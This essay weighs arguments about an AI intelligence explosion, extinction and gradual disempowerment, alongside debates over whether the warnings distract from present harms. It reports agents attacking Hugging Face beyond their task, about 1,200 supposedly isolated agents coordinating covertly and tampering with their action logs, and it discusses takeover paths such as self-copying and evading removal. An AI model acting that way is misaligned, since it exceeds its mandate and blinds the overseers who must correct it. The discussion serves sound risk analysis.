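Some defenders now reply with measurements. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use r to denote the returns to research effort. Fully automated research speeds up if r is above 1, because AI labour grows faster than the work gets harder, and slows down if r is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would mean that each doubling of efficiency takes roughly 1.8 to 1.4 times as much research as the last. If r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months.

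These estimates respond to Thorstad's point about ideas, but they don't refute his point about slow steps. Researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which need chips. If experiments matter as much as labour, doubling the researchers without adding chips makes research only 1.41 times faster (the square root of 2). In that case, even if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, and there is no explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do.

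In September, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving itself would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected rapid progress, and admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, arguing in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is helping to improve itself but that this won't lead to a sudden take-off.

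Thorstad is arguing against an extreme prediction, however, and a much smaller acceleration could still outrun correction. If research became ten times faster for two years and then slowed, he would have been right to doubt the singularity, but governments would still have had to deal with twenty years of change in two.

### What is happening inside the companies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that progress in algorithms has accounted for most of the recent gains in models' capabilities. He also wrote that, because alignment remains uncertain, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

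If Kaplan is right about algorithms, Alan Bundy was right that faster chips are not enough. But Bundy took the need for new ideas as a reason to think general intelligence was remote, and researchers have been finding them quickly, now with help from AI. Progress in software is also harder to slow than progress in hardware, because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

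AI's share of the work of developing AI has grown fast. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work.

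Such figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but nobody thinks its models are improving eight times as fast.

To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the pace had about doubled, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Depending on how they analysed the tests, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. When they included other companies' models, it was 1.4 times as fast.

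Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. Most of the tests also had clear answers, and AI is much better at such tests than at open-ended research.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubled pace to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Chips also contribute to progress, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour has to speed up by the square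 of that, or four to nine times. The easy ideas have also been running out faster, so she guesses the true figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at twelve. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Her calculation also gives sceptics some support. If researchers who work ten times faster produce only twice the progress, the feedback loop loses most of its strength with each round. She says AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

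A second measurement comes from OpenAI, which published scores for how badly 13 of its models predicted a sample of the company's own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the score has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The change is striking, but it covers less than a year and one kind of text. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models.

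Naam wrote before METR and OpenAI published these figures, and his claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration now looks weaker. His main argument still holds, because one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

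He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two would be very useful now.

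OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed with him, and later that month senior people from several companies made a similar case in the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Geoffrey Hinton; and Yoshua Bengio. In 2015 Horvitz wanted people to study the loss of control even if they thought the risk was small and distant. In 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that AI was on track to automate most AI research within a few years.

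They do not predict an intelligence explosion, but they think one is plausible enough to prepare for, because governments could not improvise a response in time. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) quotes their warning that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, their other proposals include a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow and the means to shut down dangerous experiments.

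Critics think the companies are offering far too little. The Jerusalem Post reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that "their version of pacing the frontier is ‘don’t speed up a lot’". In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt to AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He also announced a small experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

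The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had already compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop instead of slowing down a little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. A fourteen-day delay for each would total 84 days. Amodei calls the delay a first small step, and it does at least show that a company can hold back from using its best model. But 84 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

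### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Even if AI advanced too fast for anyone to correct it, the damage might still be reversible. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). The researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction, and that pandemics were a bigger threat.

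People are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many more than our species needs to survive. Whoever wanted to kill the survivors would have to keep looking for them, possibly for many years.

That is why intent matters so much in RAND's analysis. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, hide its actions or persuade people to help, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it the power to make decisions and access to critical systems. The designers of the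 Strategic Defense Initiative nearly gave that kind of authority to a much less intelligent machine.

Vermeer prefers stronger safety measures and better planning to shutting down AI research. That work could start with the four requirements, since preventing any one of them would be enough. Keeping AI out of nuclear command would help even if no one solved alignment.

Some critics reply that human analysts can't foresee what a superintelligence would think of. That is true, but it applies equally to any reassuring study, so it is a weak objection to this one. RAND's conclusion makes it much less likely that AI would wipe people out by accident while pursuing something else, because an accident would probably leave some survivors.

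But existential risk also includes permanent disempowerment. An AI that wanted to stay in control would not need to search every island for survivors, because a few scattered communities could not threaten it. It would not need to kill anyone if it could make itself impossible to remove. RAND's findings therefore count strongly against extinction but are much weaker evidence against permanent disempowerment.

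### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI progress could cause an existential catastrophe through "the gradual erosion of human influence over key societal systems". This erosion could follow from current trends and incentives, without a sudden advance or hostile AI.

Governments and companies now have practical reasons to care what people want because they depend on people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation. Suppose a country replaces most of its workers with AI over thirty years. The state comes to rely on taxes from the few companies that run the AI, much as some states rely on oil. Its police and civil service are largely automated, so a strike can no longer shut them down. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the policies, and ministers who overrule them lose ground to rivals who don't. Each step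 may have made services cheaper or better, but voters end up with very little power to change course.

This argument is a problem for people who find slow change reassuring, including those who regard AI as a normal technology. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice that they are losing influence, but it also makes each loss small enough to tolerate. The usual safety tests would also fail to detect the loss, because every system might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

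The obvious objection is that people would have thirty years to intervene. At the start, they would still have votes, property, courts and armies, and people have often used such powers to limit technologies and industries they disliked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar scenarios, observes that these accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside gradual disempowerment. Defenders of these scenarios therefore need to explain why a public backlash wouldn't happen, or why it would fail to interrupt that progress.

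Competition could be part of the explanation. A country that keeps people in charge of its factories and armed forces may fall behind one that doesn't, so its voters might choose automation even if they dislike where it leads. This makes the scenario plausible but not inevitable, and it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. For that, people would have to become unable to take back what they had given up, not just unwilling to accept the disadvantages of doing so.

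### Whether people would notice and recover

Societies learn from accidents, as Steven Pinker argues, and there was some evidence in 2026 that they can do so with AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, the heads of two leading companies had called for a slower pace, OpenAI had held back a powerful model, and the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

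This response also had limits. Both companies released new models in September while calling for restraint. The attack was also less reassuring than its modest damage suggests. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People still found out and could investigate. A more capable group might have hidden its tracks or kept copies running elsewhere, and the usual inquiry and reform might never have followed.

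Chan and colleagues give several reasons why society might keep up. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow its effects on the physical world. AI could also speed up research on safety and defence, though this would help more in some fields than in others. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of software. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

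Better data could settle much of the dispute about speed. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explains that some new algorithms work well only with more computing power. An intelligence explosion would have to happen on a roughly fixed supply of chips, so ordinary measurements may exaggerate how fast software would improve. To measure this effect, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that companies train their latest algorithms with the previous year's computing power. In his hypothetical example, an apparent threefold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold, and he expects the real correction to be small too. A large correction would make Thorstad and Naam's case much stronger.

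METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI does a much larger share of the research at Anthropic by late 2027 and progress is still only about twice as fast as it used to be, diminishing returns are probably holding it back. If progress has become four or five times as fast without a matching increase in chips, the people who fear an explosion will have been right that AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how they allocate computing power, which would let outsiders tell which of these is happening.

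Whether a failure would be final is harder to observe in advance. It would be a very bad sign if agents kept copies of themselves running for weeks while their owners tried to remove them, or if companies started learning of serious incidents mainly from the victims. Monitors that kept catching incidents early as the models improved would be a good sign.

The main test for gradual disempowerment is whether institutions ever take authority back from AI. Suppose a city has an AI system decide who gets housing benefit, and the decisions turn out to be unfair. The council has given up very little authority if it can return the job to its staff within a month. But if the last people who knew how to do the work left five years ago, the council may have to keep the system whatever voters think.

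## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms or serve the companies

If a city's AI system unfairly refuses people housing benefit, they suffer now, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Alan Bundy complained in 2017 that fear of superintelligence was obscuring the dangers of much dumber machines, and many people have agreed with him since. Some critics go further and accuse AI companies of encouraging the fear because it makes their products sound powerful. Both complaints could be true even if the risk of extinction were high.

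### An argument about limited attention

The claim that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms needs four premises:

1. Voters, lawmakers, funders and researchers can attend to only so much.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a noticeable share of their attention.
3. If the warnings stopped, present harms would get that share.
4. The attention would do more good there.

A newspaper that drops a story about extinction may replace it with one about share prices, although critics often assume that present harms would get the attention. A reader alarmed by a story about extinction might also wonder what else AI companies are getting wrong.

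Whether the attention given to extinction would do more good elsewhere depends largely on the size of the risk. People will think the subject gets too little attention if they put the chance of extinction at one in ten, and too much if they put it at one in a billion. Those who call the warnings a distraction are mostly assuming that the risk is small, so their argument can't show that it is.

### What people thought after reading the warnings

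Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the warnings make the public care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

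Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read about extinction and the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
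| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

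Hoes does not seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the paper, in which she called the existential worry "sci-fi doom".

The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines do not make readers forget about bias and lost jobs, but weaker evidence about what years of such headlines might do. The questions mentioned immediate harms, so they may have reminded readers of problems that the headlines had made them forget. Readers could also rate both dangers highly, so the ratings do not show how a minister with time for only one bill would choose between them.

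### Laws, money and research

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a study of the public cannot show what happens to funding, expertise or regulation. The evidence on those is patchier.

Warnings of extinction have reached lawmakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the Statement on AI Risk to the European Parliament in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think this speculation hampers the regulation of present harms.

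But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could be just as disruptive. That same month he signed laws on deepfakes, convincing fake recordings or images of real people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites his decisions as evidence that politicians still deal with present harms, along with President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

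These cases show that the warnings did not crowd out everything else, though they leave open what California would have passed without the months of argument over SB 1047.

Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funds as interest in extinction grew, but those organisations might have received more without that interest. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and some critics attribute the rise to talk of all-powerful machines. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

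*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias. The two groups mostly work separately, but this doesn't show that one field takes people or money from the other. A safety researcher who lost her grant would probably not start studying bias, although the funder might give the money to somebody who does.

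It is also unclear how much attention the warnings hold. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which had more than 150 million views within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Most of the evidence that the warnings don't distract from present harms comes from 2023 and 2024, so it may understate how much attention extinction takes up now.

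### Whether ordinary precautions would be enough

A critic who drops the claim about distraction could still argue that superintelligence needs no separate study, because fixing familiar problems would deal with it too. Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments of this kind.

Swoboda and colleagues call one of these arguments the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or gullible, so society should work on those failings, which it has good reason to do anyway. This is close to Bundy's view that the trouble starts when people trust a machine with work it can't do. Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms. But if every possible disaster is put down to human frailty, including a failure to foresee what a superintelligence would do, the argument is no longer any help in deciding what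 to work on. People might have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

The other argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. (He has since become worried, mainly about misuse.) The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy.

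Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack, persuade or copy itself past any obstacle people put in its way. They infer too quickly from the definition of a superintelligence that it would succeed, since the two sides disagree partly about how much its abilities would achieve in the physical world. They are more convincing when they doubt that companies would agree not to build one, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

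They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion.

### How improbable a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price thought this broke a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) compares the editorial to NASA's response to its engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The engineers had warned that cold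 weather could make the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets fail, and officials dismissed them with open disdain. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests holding AI to a safety standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still gives it a 1% chance of doing so, which is 100,000 times higher. Price concludes that people who want to set the subject aside have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to study it.

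This is a good reply to people who want to stop all talk of extinction, but it doesn't answer those who only want less of it. The rule explains why society should not ignore a 1% risk, but it doesn't settle whether that risk deserves a tenth of the research budget or half. Nor could anyone show that a wholly new technology has less than a one in ten million chance of causing disaster. Price himself wants people to work on both kinds of risk together. He is not a neutral party, since he was once academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as he mentions in a preprint of the article (Price, 2023).

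### The accusation that fear sells AI

One of the two main accusations from critics who suspect a commercial motive is that the warnings are advertising. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings can be sincere and still help to sell the product (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that society has let the industry "set the terms of debate".

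The other accusation is that companies want regulation to keep out competitors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies an old theory about bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported them because a ban was good for business. In this version, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists and AI companies are the bootleggers. Suppose a government required every developer to buy a licence for $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close.

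Employees who warn about extinction insist that they mean it, both in the videos that Palisade Research collected and in Coxon's post, where he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have received his shares. Constantin reports that Coxon argued he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites the 2024 round of Katja Grace's survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Most of them were academics with no link to a company, so they had no AI products to sell. In 2023 the share had ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, so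 worry may not have grown much.

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, is more ambiguous evidence. The company warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The section on risks has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

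Every company that goes public has to list its risks, and lawyers include remote ones because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore poor evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is. But if Anthropic wanted only to sound powerful, it would not need to admit that it may lose the ability to tell whether its product is safe.

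The evidence makes it very hard to believe that the fear is fake. It is weaker against the criticism from Seymour and Serazio, who accept that people such as Coxon are sincere. Seymour thinks even sincere fear gives companies an excuse, because people who believe that somebody will build a dangerous machine can persuade themselves that they should be the ones to build it.

### Interests on the other side

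Several technology executives dispute the warnings, although one would expect most AI companies to use fear if it were such good advertising. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, attacks Geoffrey Hinton's estimates, and Yann LeCun dismisses the danger while running his own AI company. Swoboda and colleagues quote similar scepticism from Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. They also point out that industries usually play down the harm they do, as tobacco and energy companies did.

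Companies can also exploit the fear of regulatory capture. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes businesses that raise the alarm about capture to avoid being regulated at all. It is therefore more useful to ask what a proposed rule would do than who supports it. For example, a licence fee that only the largest companies can afford protects them from competitors, but a safety test that applies only to the most expensive models mainly burdens those same companies.

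Governments and academics have interests as well. A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. Researchers who study bias compete with those who study extinction for grants and public attention. Even Bundy had a stake, because his field, automated reasoning, works on some of the remedies he called for.

### When a motive should lower our trust

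A man who sells smoke alarms may be right that your house is on fire. His motive is a good reason to check for smoke yourself, but it isn't evidence that he's wrong.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI seriously threatens humanity. An employee whose company profits from alarm would warn her 90% of the time if the threat were real and 60% of the time if it were not. His warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. An academic with nothing to gain would also warn her 90% of the time if the threat were real, but only 15% of the time if it were not. That warning should raise her estimate to 40%. If the employee would have said the same thing either way, his warning gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate from 10%.

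Motives matter most when listeners have to take a speaker's word, as they do with Evan Hubinger's estimate. They matter less for Joseph Carlsmith's estimate because anyone can check his premises, although he worked for a grant-maker that was worried about AI. LeCun's argument that language models don't understand the physical world can also be judged on the evidence, whatever his company sells.

People deserve more trust when they stand to lose something by speaking. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he was saying, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

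### What both sides want, and where they conflict

People who disagree completely about extinction often want the same precautions. Bundy asked for explanations, verification and warnings about a system's limits, which also appeal to researchers who fear misaligned AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of 3,555 papers, finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

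Both sides also want people to stay in control of weapons. Bundy campaigned against an automated missile defence in the 1980s, and Richards and his co-authors, who think existential risk from AI is an illusion, would do everything possible to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

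Reducing present harms may even reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, two nuclear powers would find it harder to calm a crisis if neither could tell a real video of the other's president from a fake.

But some of their policies do conflict:

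| Policy | Why people who fear extinction want it | Why people focused on present harms may object |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the development of the strongest models | Researchers need time to learn how to control them | It delays useful products and does nothing about faulty systems already in use |
| Stop the public from downloading powerful models | Nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release | It leaves a few large companies in control |
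| Concentrate regulation on the largest models | They are the likeliest to escape human control | A small, cheap program can wrongly refuse someone a loan |
| Pay for research on hidden aims and deception | Ordinary tests may miss them | The same money could pay for checks on software that police and employers use |

Compromise is fairly easy on research funding and regulation. A government can divide a research budget, and it can pass one law for the largest models and another for any program that decides who gets a loan. Compromise is much harder on whether people should be able to download models, because a developer either releases a model's parameters or keeps them. A university that wants to inspect a model for bias needs the same access that would let a criminal remove its safeguards. The developer could let approved researchers study the model on the company's computers, but then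 the company would choose who gets to investigate it.
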